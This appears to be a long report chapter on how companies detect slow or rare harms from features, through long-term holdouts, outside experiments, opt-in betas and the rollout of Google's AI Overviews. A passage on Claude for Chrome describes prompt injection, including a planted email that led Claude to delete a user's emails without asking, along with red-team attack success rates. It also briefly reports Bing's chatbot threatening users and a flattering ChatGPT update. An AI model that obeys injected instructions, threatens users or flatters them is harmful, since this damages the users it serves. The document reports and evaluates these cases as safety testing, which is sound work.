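A slow effect can be hard to see while a feature is still running. If Google shows more ads on a search results page, people click on more ads straight away because there are more to click on. Over time they may also learn that the ads are not worth their attention, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so it can hide a gradual loss of interest.

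Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate the effects. In the first, one group sees a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while another sees the normal ads. Google then shows both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often people click comes from what they learned during the three months.

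The second method gives results sooner. Each day, Google picks a new random set of users who usually see the unchanged ads and shows them the changed ads for that day only. It compares them with users who have seen the changed ads for weeks, so both groups see the same ads that day but only the second has had time to get used to them.

In ten tests that varied the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and a single learning rate fitted all ten tests reasonably well. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the full paper, attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. The researchers found a strong effect on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. They report that the cut benefited both users and the business, although a short test might have supported showing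 more ads.

Google tracked browsers through cookies, small files that people can delete, so the people it could follow for months may have been unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because ad quality predicted the changes so reliably.

The maker of an AI writing assistant could use the first method to check whether users have lost writing skills. After six months, it would switch the assistant off for a week, so that neither the users nor the holdout group had it, and compare what the two groups wrote. While switched on, the assistant could hide any decline in the users' own writing.

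### Facebook's users without ads

Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users without ads in their newsfeed since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company assigns people to this group at random, using a calculation on their account ID numbers, and that they stay in it for as long as they use Facebook. New accounts keep joining, so the group does not run out of members as people leave.

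In spring 2022, the researchers asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a payment of between $5 and $100, and told them that some of the offers would be real. They estimated that half of users would accept a payment of $31.95 among people without ads and $31.04 among people with them. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. The survey would probably have detected a gap larger than $3.18.

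But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a clear difference. Ads could annoy people, send them to other websites, or take the place of more absorbing posts, and the experiment can't show which. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the payments a better guide to people's welfare than time spent. Anyone who treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction would conclude from the same experiment that ads make Facebook worse. Several of the researchers work for Meta, which owns Facebook and earns its money from these ads.

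A long holdout can also miss the people it most needs to count, those who left because of the feature. The researchers checked whether ads had driven many people away by comparing the ages of accounts in the two groups. The median age was more than 11 years in both and differed by only 11 days, so ads had probably not driven many people away. But accounts that old predate the experiment, so some people in the ad-free group may have seen newsfeed ads before 2013, even though the paper describes them as never having done so.

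### What Twitter's holdout showed about politics

In 2016, Twitter began using machine learning to choose and order posts on its home timeline. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Another 4% formed a comparison group with the new timeline. By 2020, the 1% included nearly 2 million daily active accounts.

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used the two groups to measure whose posts the new timeline spread further. If a set of posts reached 10% of the people with the old timeline and 15% of those with the new one, its amplification was 50%. The researchers calculated this for posts that national legislators in seven countries made from 3,634 accounts between April and mid-August 2020.

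The new timeline amplified every major party, in some cases by more than 200%, more than tripling their audience. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. They found no evidence for the common belief that the timeline favoured the far left and far right over moderate parties.

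The right's advantage appeared only when the researchers measured each party's combined audience. When they compared individual politicians, party made no detectable difference. Both results can be true because several politicians from one party may reach the same people, so a party's audience is not the sum of its members' audiences.

Users could not have reported this pattern, because nobody can see from their own timeline which politicians reach other people. Twitter had used the holdout to improve its ranking, but researchers could also use it in 2020 to study a different question about a feature launched four years earlier. Complaint forms and stop rules mostly catch harms that somebody has already noticed or described. A holdout can also help find harms that nobody thought of at launch, if the company has kept the relevant records.

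The comparison can also favour the feature. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on the same holdout, which found that people with the old timeline saw about 38% fewer posts a day but had about an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts.

### Whether switching a feature off undoes its effects

A company can withdraw a feature it finds harmful, but some of the effects on users may last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied this on X (formerly Twitter) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers paid active US users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

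Before the experiment, 1,206 participants used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one. About half of each group had to switch feeds, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table shows the differences between those who switched and those who stayed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
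| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect on those opinions, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

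The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they went back to the chronological feed. At the end of the study, some participants ran a browser extension that recorded what each feed would show them. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, people who had switched to the algorithm for seven weeks had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than people who had not switched.

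The study does not show directly that the opinions last, because the researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The people who lost the algorithm had already been using it, and the people who gained it had previously chosen not to use it. Weighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits changed the results little, but the groups could still differ in personality. The feed recordings made at the end of the study came from only 599 people.

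In 2020, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers had expected the change to reduce polarisation, but they found no detectable effect on it or on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the participants were still following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. If so, a company that launches a feature to everyone cannot recreate the missing comparison group by removing the feature for some people a year later. Unless it sets aside a group before the launch, it may conclude that the feature never had an effect.

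For the same reason, a rollback ends exposure but may not end the harm. Restoring an older version of ChatGPT does not undo the decisions people made on the flattering version's advice.

### Experiments by outsiders

Outside researchers cannot assign a platform's users to a holdout, but they can recruit volunteers and change what appears in their browsers. Gauthier and colleagues describe a recent study by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) that did this without needing X's cooperation. A browser extension moved posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, which affected how people felt about the two political sides.

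*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) applied the method to AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google shows with many search results. The researchers randomly assigned 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer to three groups for two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For another, an extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Few people worked out what the study was about. The third group went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

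Google showed an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people with the summaries clicked on 0.38 ordinary results on average, compared with 0.61 for people without them, a reduction of 38%. Both groups searched equally often, so other websites lost about ten visits for every 100 searches. A later version of the study (Agarwal, 2026) gives a reduction of 39.8%. According to PPC Land, the two main groups contained 770 people, who made about 68,000 different searches.

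People with and without the summaries were equally satisfied with their searches. If Google judged the feature by user satisfaction, a holdout would show no harm and no benefit, even though publishers, who are in neither group, lost more than a third of their clicks from these searches. To find harm to people who do not use a feature, a company has to measure something outside the product.

The two-week experiment was too short to show the effects of relying on summaries for a year. Most participants had probably seen AI Overviews long before the study began in January 2026, so it measured the effect of removing the summaries. If people had already got used to reading less, two weeks without them might not change that. Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because many people dropped out of that group and some installed other extensions to avoid the redirection.

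Outsiders also have to rely on people who agree to take part, which brings back selection bias, but those people know they are in a study. Gauthier and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and consent from every participant. No institutional ethics board reviewed the ad-free study on Facebook, although people who answered its survey agreed to its terms.

### When the two groups affect each other

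Twitter's new timeline had some effect on people who still had the old one, because they saw posts that others had found through the new one and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect such spillover to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the new timeline's effect.

Suppose a new feed raises the share of hostile posts that people see from 10% to 14%. Writers notice that hostility gets attention and produce more of it, which raises the share in the holdout group's feed to 12%. The difference between the groups is two percentage points, but the new feed has raised the share by four points for most people and by two for the holdout group. If writers responded strongly enough, the two groups could look almost the same while the whole platform became more hostile.

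The experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has a similar problem. It measures what happens when one person stops seeing ads while everyone else continues to see them. If all ads disappeared, product prices and the content available on Facebook might change too. Similarly, if websites lost enough readers to AI Overviews that they closed, people in the holdout group would lose those websites too, so comparing them with other users would not reveal the loss.

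Meta's 2020 experiments cannot reveal the long-term effects of divisive content on publishers and politicians, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. A company could reduce spillover between test groups by withholding a feature from whole countries, but it would have only a few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

### Changing settings and unpublished results

A holdout group stays the same only if the company leaves it alone, and the feature given to the other group usually keeps changing. Twitter kept changing its ranking during the experiment, partly in response to differences between the groups. Huszár and colleagues therefore measured the 2020 timeline rather than the version Twitter launched in 2016.

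Outside researchers may not know about such changes, which led to a dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments. Facebook users with the chronological feed saw 70% more content from untrustworthy sources than those with the usual algorithm, which seemed to show that the algorithm protects users from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims about voting. The algorithm would then have shown less untrustworthy content during the study than at other times. The comparison may still be right for those months, since the researchers assigned people at random, but it is a poor guide to what the algorithm does in an ordinary year.

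The public also depends on companies to look at their holdouts and publish what they find. Staff from several platforms told the workshop that their companies had kept people on chronological feeds for long periods, but much of the evidence remains private. Cunningham and colleagues could document some of Facebook's results only because internal documents had leaked. The two-year result on Facebook's quality rules comes from a journalist's book. The political findings from Twitter's experiment were published five years after it began.

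The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. It also recommends measuring harm to people at particular risk, which would address the problem of averages hiding harm to small groups. Such a rule would need to specify what platforms measure, because otherwise a platform could comply by publishing a year of figures on time spent.

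### Holdouts for chatbots

It is unclear whether any AI developer keeps a long-term holdout for a chatbot, since a developer could do so without announcing it. The experiments by Twitter, Facebook and Google all concern feeds, notifications or ads. The reviews OpenAI listed for its April 2025 update did not include keeping a group of users on the older version for months.

ChatGPT has enough users for a holdout group. It had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a holdout of 0.5%, the share in Facebook's ad-free group, would have contained 2.5 million people. Detecting a 10% rise in signs of psychosis or mania requires 2.3 million people per group.

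Deciding what to withhold would be harder. Developers replace their models every few months, so a group kept on an old model for a year would also miss later safety improvements, and the developer would have to pay to keep the old model running. A developer could more easily withhold a single feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations or its reminders to come back, and give the group every other update. Even then, some people in the group would notice that their friends' chatbots remembered things and theirs did not, and might switch to a competitor or open a second account.

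## Opt-in betas and previews

In an opt-in beta, a company gives a feature early to a few people who volunteer, whereas in a holdout it keeps the feature from a few people. Google tested its AI search summaries on volunteers through a programme called Search Labs, and OpenAI has promised an opt-in phase for some models. Because volunteers differ from the public, a company can learn the wrong things from them. It can also fail to act on what they report, as Microsoft did in 2018.

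### Lost files in a Windows update

Microsoft gives early versions of Windows to volunteers in its Windows Insider Program. Testers report problems through an app called Feedback Hub, where other testers can vote for them. Before Microsoft released the October 2018 update of Windows 10, some testers reported that files had vanished from their computers. Few people voted for these reports, and Microsoft overlooked them.

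The update came out on 2 October, according to GamesBeat's *Microsoft starts testing fixed Windows 10 October 2018 Update*. Some customers lost files too, and Microsoft paused the release two days later. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the data loss at one install in 10,000. At that point only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get the update, so these customers had also chosen to install it early, though few probably thought of themselves as testers.

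The fault came from a fix for an earlier complaint. Windows lets people redirect a standard folder, such as Documents, to a second drive or another location. After the previous update, some people who had done this complained of an empty duplicate folder, so Microsoft wrote code to remove the duplicates. Because Microsoft also changed the order of steps in the update, the code deleted old folders that still had files in them.

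Only someone who had redirected a folder and left files behind could lose anything. If 100,000 volunteers had installed the update and lost files at the same rate as the public, ten of them would have been affected. Even if all ten had voted for the same report, it would have ranked far below a complaint about an ugly icon from one tester in a hundred. Votes measure how common a problem is, so a rare fault will rank low even if it destroys people's work.

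Microsoft responded by adding a field to Feedback Hub where testers could rate a problem's severity. It expected this to help it notice "the most impactful issues even when feedback volume is low". It also gave the corrected update to Insiders on 9 October, before offering it to the public again. According to Neowin's *Microsoft releases Windows 10 build 17763.107 to Insiders*, the original release had skipped the Release Preview ring, whose testers normally get updates shortly before the public. While Microsoft was testing the correction, users reported another major fault, in how Windows extracted ZIP files. *Microsoft re-releases Windows 10 October 2018 Update today after pulling it offline* (Warren, 2018) reported that the public release resumed on 13 November, six weeks after the first attempt.

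### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft learned about the volunteers' experience much faster in February 2023. On 7 February it launched a preview of its Bing search engine with an AI chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). People had to join a waitlist, and Microsoft was still letting them in on 3 March (OnMSFT, *The new Bing gets major updates and enhancements to improve usability*, 2023).

Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot became strange or hostile. In one it wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Willison collected some of the oddest examples on a page that more than a million people visited. Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could repeat itself or be provoked by users. Around 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and each user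 to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

The Bing preview exposed a fault that depended on unusually long conversations, and Microsoft had a remedy in place about ten days after the launch, while much of the public was still waiting for access. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, so ordinary searchers would rarely have talked to Bing for long enough to see the problem. People who join a waitlist for a new chatbot are more likely to keep it talking for an hour to see what happens and to publish the result, so selection bias helped expose the fault in this case.

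Limiting the length of conversations was a crude remedy. It ended them before the model became confused but didn't make the model better at long ones, and it applied to everyone. Microsoft then raised the limits in steps. By 14 March they were 15 turns per conversation and 150 a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023). Fifteen turns was about the length at which Microsoft had first seen problems.

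Users could easily recognize a threat from a search engine as a fault, but the preview would have been less useful for finding believable mistakes, such as a wrong dose for a common medicine.

### Recall and the researchers who got there first

Recall, a Windows feature, regularly saves images of the screen so that people can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June 2024, switched on by default, to every owner of a Copilot+ PC, a new line of computers built to run AI. Before that date, security researchers examined an early copy and found that Recall kept its records in a database on the computer that other people with access to the machine could read. An intruder or a jealous partner could have gone through weeks of someone's messages and browsing.

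PC Gamer reported that concern about this database led Microsoft to promise better protection and then to change the launch. According to Neowin, Microsoft first made Recall opt-in and then removed it from the first wave of the new computers. Five days before the planned launch, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Windows Insiders would try Recall first. Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) records that Insiders received it on 22 November, except those whose computers had AMD or Intel chips, who received it on 6 December.

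Outsiders, rather than the volunteers, therefore found Recall's main flaw, in the weeks between the announcement and the planned launch. Finding a fault that occurs only occasionally can take many users, but the exposed database was in every copy, so one researcher with one copy could find it. If Microsoft had switched Recall on without notice, researchers would probably have found the flaw about as quickly, but the database would already have held people's records.

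Microsoft released Recall generally in April 2025, still opt-in, with encryption and a filter meant to skip passwords and card numbers. The technology site Tom's Hardware had shown in December 2024, during the preview, that the filter let some card numbers through, and The Register found in August 2025 that it still missed some card numbers and passwords. This looks more like the Windows update than like Bing, because Tom's Hardware reported the fault before the general release and it persisted afterward.

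Making Recall opt-in protects only the person who chooses whether to use it. Someone who turns it on also records what friends and patients send them. For this reason, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its window on Windows 11 in May 2025.

### A pilot for an AI that uses the browser

Anthropic's Chrome extension lets its AI model Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the AI obeys them. In one test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

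Anthropic widened access in three steps and published the results of attacks at each one. All of the figures come from Anthropic's own testing.

| Step | Who could use it | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, from a waitlist | 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each setting | About 1% |
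| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks collected from professional testers | None for three recent models, 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the second from its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* and the third from its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

The rows don't show a trend, because the tests differ. When Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the November figure of about 1%, was run on the 2026 test with the strongest safeguards available in November, 16.7% of attacks succeeded. A company could meet its own threshold by keeping an old test after its models have learned to resist the attacks in it. Anthropic retired its first test when the attack success rate reached zero.

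At the start of the pilot, an attack that Claude encountered had an 11.2% chance of succeeding when the agent worked without asking permission, a mode Anthropic did not recommend. Willison called this "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such a product. By default, Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. The rate also covers only cases where Claude encounters an attack, and most web pages contain none.

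Anthropic ran a pilot because no internal test can copy the variety of sites and requests in real browsing, or the attacks that criminals will invent. But it chose testers whose computers held nothing sensitive or safety-critical, blocked financial sites, and advised against using Claude on legal or medical ones. These precautions were responsible, and they meant the pilot could reveal little about attacks on people's bank accounts. Criminals also gain little by designing attacks for only 1,000 people.

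Anthropic does not say in its three announcements how many real attacks the pilot users met. It says it trains Claude on attacks found by its own automated systems, by outside testers and by monitoring real use, but not how much came from each, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic learned much from the volunteers or mainly gained time to improve the defences before more people were exposed. The general release also gives Claude more freedom than it had by default in the pilot. Claude can now act without approval for each step, while a second model checks every action against the user's request.

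### How volunteers differ from other users

Mozilla releases new Firefox code first in Nightly, then in Beta, and then in the stable release, which most people use. In August 2010 it surveyed its beta users and received over 30,000 replies, a response rate of about 7%. Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reports that 96% were male, over 75% were younger than 35 and 71% rated their own technical skills as advanced. Mozilla called the group "far from representative". Respondents may be keener than other beta users, which would make beta users seem less representative than they are. But Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* still describes Firefox Beta as a version for developers and early adopters.

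Firefox Nightly users also tend to have more powerful computers, according to *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* (Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio, 2024). The paper describes a network fault that made Firefox freeze. The fault was present in both Nightly and Beta, but so few users encountered it there that developers overlooked it until it reached the stable release.

Beta users can be less likely than release users to have the hardware a new feature needs. When Mozilla was planning to test WebRender, a new way of drawing web pages, in Firefox 66, about 2.5% of beta users had the required graphics hardware, compared with 5% of release users, according to *Size WebRender experiment for release 66* by tdsmith. The planned test would enrol only about 0.06% of weekly release users, but that was four or five times as many people as Mozilla was observing in the beta. For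 features that depend on unusual hardware, a small random sample of release users can be more useful than an entire beta programme. The smallest rise in crashes that a test of this size could detect was still about 7%.

Volunteers can resemble everyone else on some traits and hardly at all on others. In *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018) compared 77,028 beta testers of security software from the company ESET with 499,142 standard users. Their computers were alike. Only 52 standard users had a combination of processor speed, memory and Windows version that no tester had. Their countries were very different:

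| Country | Share of standard users | Share of beta testers |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 16.2% | 3.0% |
| United States | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| India | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Testers were also nearly three years younger on average and more often worked as computer technicians. This group was probably good enough for testing software that must not crash, but it might not be for testing the email summaries. If the tool read 3/4 as 4 March, it would mislead people in countries that write the day first, and testers drawn mostly from the United States would hardly notice.

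Performance data from people who opt in can be fairly representative. Fewer than 3% of the pre-release users Mozilla asked in 2011 agreed to share such data. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) compared start-up times from people who shared their data with those from almost everyone and found no reliable difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of several percent.

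Use of the product itself is much more misleading. Harter found in *Controlled Experiments* that 80% of people who opened a PDF in Firefox came back the following week, compared with 45% of those who did not. The PDF viewer did not cause the difference, because people who use Firefox a lot both open more PDFs and are more likely to come back. For the same reason, people who ran into errors were more likely to come back than people who did not. Someone who judged a beta by whether its users stayed could conclude that errors do no harm.

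### Correcting for the difference

Statisticians can adjust for some of the differences between beta users and the public. Suppose a feature harms one in 10,000 experts and five in 10,000 other people, and experts make up 70% of the beta but 20% of the public. The beta will show 2.2 harms per 10,000 people, while the public would suffer 4.2. If the company knows which beta users are experts, it can weight each group's rate by its share of the public, which gives the correct rate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2.

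The correction works only if the non-experts who volunteer are like those who do not. If non-expert volunteers read the instructions more carefully and suffer two harms per 10,000 instead of five, the beta will show 1.3 harms per 10,000 and the corrected figure will be 1.8, still less than half the true rate.

When there are many traits to match on, analysts usually combine them into one number, the estimated chance that a person would opt in. They then compare each volunteer with people who had a similar chance but stayed out. This is called propensity score matching.

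Microsoft tested how well methods for correcting volunteers' results work. In December 2022, it switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of one set of computers. In a similar set, users had turned the feature on themselves on 4.5% of computers. These volunteers used their computers more often and more intensively than other people did. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) corrects the volunteers' results and compares them with the effect measured in the randomized set.

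The corrected estimate matched the experiment for a general measure of performance, but not for the outcome the feature was designed to change, where the best estimate was a fall of 54% and the true fall was 43%. Young and Dillon tried several methods, and none did much better than a plain comparison of volunteers with everyone else. They think the records lacked an important trait, because the recorded traits could barely predict this outcome.

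Analysts often check how strong an unrecorded trait would have to be to cancel an estimated effect, but this check did not reveal the mistake. It made the wrong estimate look solid and the right one fragile because it mostly measures how large an effect is. A large estimate is hard to reduce to zero even when it is a quarter too big.

To keep the comparison fair, Young and Dillon also had to drop about a third of the computers, nearly all because their users were very unlikely to opt in. The corrected result does not cover those users, who would get the feature in a default-on launch but provide almost no data in a beta.

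Corrections for self-selection can do worse than this. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) tested four methods on settings that a platform's users had chosen, such as a filter that hides low-quality notifications. All four did poorly, and they got the direction of the effect wrong for every setting except that filter. People who turn off such settings may be unusually heavy users, or may have noticed that something was missing. Their reasons for choosing are related to the outcome, and companies rarely record those reasons.

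### What makes volunteers useful

Recruiting more varied testers is therefore better than correcting the figures afterwards. After its 2010 survey, Mozilla said it would look for more women, older people and less technical users.

If its testers are varied, a company can also estimate the risk from faults it has not yet found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) proposes dividing the number of faults that exactly one tester has met by the number of testers, because many faults seen once imply many more that nobody has seen. If 10,000 people try a feature and 30 of its faults have each affected only one of them, at most about 0.3% of users should meet a fault that no tester has seen.

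The method needs automatic records of every encounter with a fault. People seldom report a fault that someone else has already reported, so a list of reports does not show how many people each fault affected. The estimate also assumes that future users resemble the testers. Each problem that only one person has met raises the estimate of what remains undiscovered, whereas in Feedback Hub, which ranked problems by votes, such a problem fell to the bottom of the list.

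Automatic records will not show that a believable summary is wrong, so somebody also has to read testers' reports. Sorting them by severity makes this manageable. If 100,000 testers send 5,000 reports a week and mark 2% of them as severe, one person can read those 100 reports in a day or two. Some testers will exaggerate, but reading a few dozen false alarms is far better than letting the feature delete people's documents.

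Reports of problems are of little use if the people who read them cannot stop the launch. OpenAI released the flattering update despite its expert testers' misgivings. Microsoft, by contrast, postponed Recall five days before its launch date, and the first volunteers got it five months later. That decision was expensive because computer makers were counting on sales of the new machines. A warning that arrives after the launch date is public has to outweigh such costs, so the same report is more likely to change the outcome early in a beta than in its last week.

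## Google's AI Overviews: from opt-in trial to default

Google tested its AI search summaries on volunteers for about a year, then turned them on by default for people in the United States in May 2024. Because Google released much the same feature both ways, this is the fullest comparison available between an opt-in trial and a default-on launch. People noticed absurd answers within days of the launch, but believable mistakes about health lasted much longer, even though hundreds of millions of people were using the feature.

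### A year of volunteers

The trial began in May 2023, when Google invited people in the United States, in *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, to sign up through Search Labs, its programme for early experiments. The feature, then called Search Generative Experience, placed an AI-written answer with links above the ordinary search results. Google warned that the technology had "known limitations" and restricted the types of question that would produce an answer.

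By that autumn the trial had revealed a recurring fault. According to Google's *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search*, when a question contained a false or offensive assumption, the answer sometimes seemed to confirm it, even if the web pages it drew on were reliable. Google was training its model to recognise such questions. It also opened the trial to teenagers and reported that users aged 18 to 24 were especially positive about the feature.

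In March 2024 Google began showing the summaries to some people who had not signed up. Schwartz's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* reported that the test covered a small percentage of US search traffic, and that Google wanted to learn what a more general population would think of the summaries. The test addressed selection bias among users but not among questions, because Google chose queries for which it had high confidence in the answers, such as how to get marks off painted walls. These users therefore saw the summaries mainly where errors were least likely.

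When Google (2024) announced the launch, the test results it shared were that people outside Search Labs had searched more and been more satisfied. Neither measure is a good way to detect wrong answers that people believe.

The volunteers had used the summaries billions of times, according to Google's *Generative AI in Search*. Google expected hundreds of millions of people to have access within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year. It also said the summaries now ran on a new version of its Gemini model, customised for search. The year of testing had therefore covered earlier versions of the feature, so some faults that appeared after launch may have been new.

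### Glue, rocks and The Onion

People began posting the summaries' mistakes almost at once. Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes*, published the week after the launch, listed summaries that gave dangerously wrong advice about rattlesnake bites, gave the wrong number of US presidents and falsely claimed that Barack Obama is a Muslim. One summary suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, an idea that seems to have come from a joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating rocks, and others repeated stories from the satirical newspaper The Onion as fact.

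About two weeks after the launch, Google published a post, *AI Overviews*, explaining what had gone wrong. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious web pages discuss the question, but a company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article about it, and the summary used that page. The answer about glue came from a discussion forum. In a small number of other cases, the feature had misread the language on a page.

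Google said it had tested the feature extensively, using red teams, samples of typical queries and a share of real search traffic, but that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Many of the searches were new, and some were nonsense that people seemed to have typed to make the feature fail.

This explanation is fair for the rocks answer, since a sample of typical queries would not contain a question that nobody asks. It is less convincing for the glue answer, because cheese sliding off a pizza is an ordinary problem. Finding these faults also did not necessarily take millions of people. The trial had already produced billions of answers, but it seems to have lacked people asking silly questions, which a small team can do deliberately. One person asking such questions could find the rocks answer, much as one security researcher with one copy of Recall could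 find its flaw.

Margaret Mitchell, a former AI ethics researcher at Google, described the errors at the time as "clearly foreseeable harms" and said that critics were pointing them out before anything like a child's death happened. Google's own trial supports her view. The question about rocks assumes that people should eat some, and Google had known for months that its summaries could treat false assumptions in a question as true. The earlier answers drew on sound pages and the answer about rocks drew on a joke, but testers with a list of absurd questions would probably still have found something similar. Google has not said what its red teams found. They may have missed such answers, or Google may have known of them and thought them too rare to matter.

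The publicity also produced false reports. Google said people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. In the earlier worked example, five reports were enough for staff to notice a fault, but after a launch this prominent, staff first have to find out which reports are real. Google could check its own records, but a member of the public who repeated the search might see a different answer or none, and would not know whether Google had fixed the fault or someone had invented it.

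Google made more than a dozen technical changes within about two weeks and left the feature on. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and restricted the use of forum posts where they could give misleading advice. It also stopped showing summaries for some queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. These changes probably dealt with many more cases than those in the screenshots, since Google said it looked for patterns rather than only correcting individual queries.

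### What "one in 7 million" measures

In the same post, Google said it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which a summary appeared. At a rate of exactly one in 7 million, a tester would need about 21 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, as calculated earlier.

The time needed to cover 21 million queries depends on how widely the feature is launched. If summaries appear on 100 million different queries a day, a launch to everyone would cover that many in about five hours, and a launch to a random 1% of traffic would take about three weeks. A group of 5,000 volunteers, each asking 20 new questions a day, would take seven months. A wide launch therefore finds violations this rare much faster than a small beta.

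The Search Labs trial was large enough to find violations at the rate Google gave, provided that volunteers asked the same kinds of question as the public and that someone recognised a violation when it occurred. If the trial produced 2 billion summaries and only one in 100 answered a question that nobody else had asked, it covered 20 million unique queries. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation was about 94%, so Google may well have seen some.

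The figure also counts only policy violations, which Google describes as information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise in breach of its rules. An answer that gave the wrong number of presidents would presumably not count. The figure includes only the violations that Google found, and Google did not say how it looked for them. Because it counts unique queries, a harmful summary adds the same amount to the total whether one person or 100,000 people read it after typing the same words.

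### Mistakes that look like good answers

People didn't need medical training to recognise that an AI Overview recommending eating rocks was wrong. Those who saw it found it funny and told others, so the reporting rate was unusually high. The joke may also have protected people. In the interview study *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, one participant scrolled past an AI Overview on a medical term because "this was the Google AI" that had recommended eating rocks. About a third of the participants commented on the summaries, and five said they skipped them.

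In early 2025 the British Liver Trust, a charity, noticed that Google's AI summary of the normal range for liver blood tests could mislead people. It described the problem in a report by health organisations, the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The first summary listed numbers that were accurate only for adult men, and ignored differences of sex, ethnicity and age. Its sources were three American pages and one Indian one, and the charity wrote that the ranges could differ from those used in Britain by up to a factor of ten. The summary also had no warning that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so someone could read it, feel reassured and skip a follow-up appointment.

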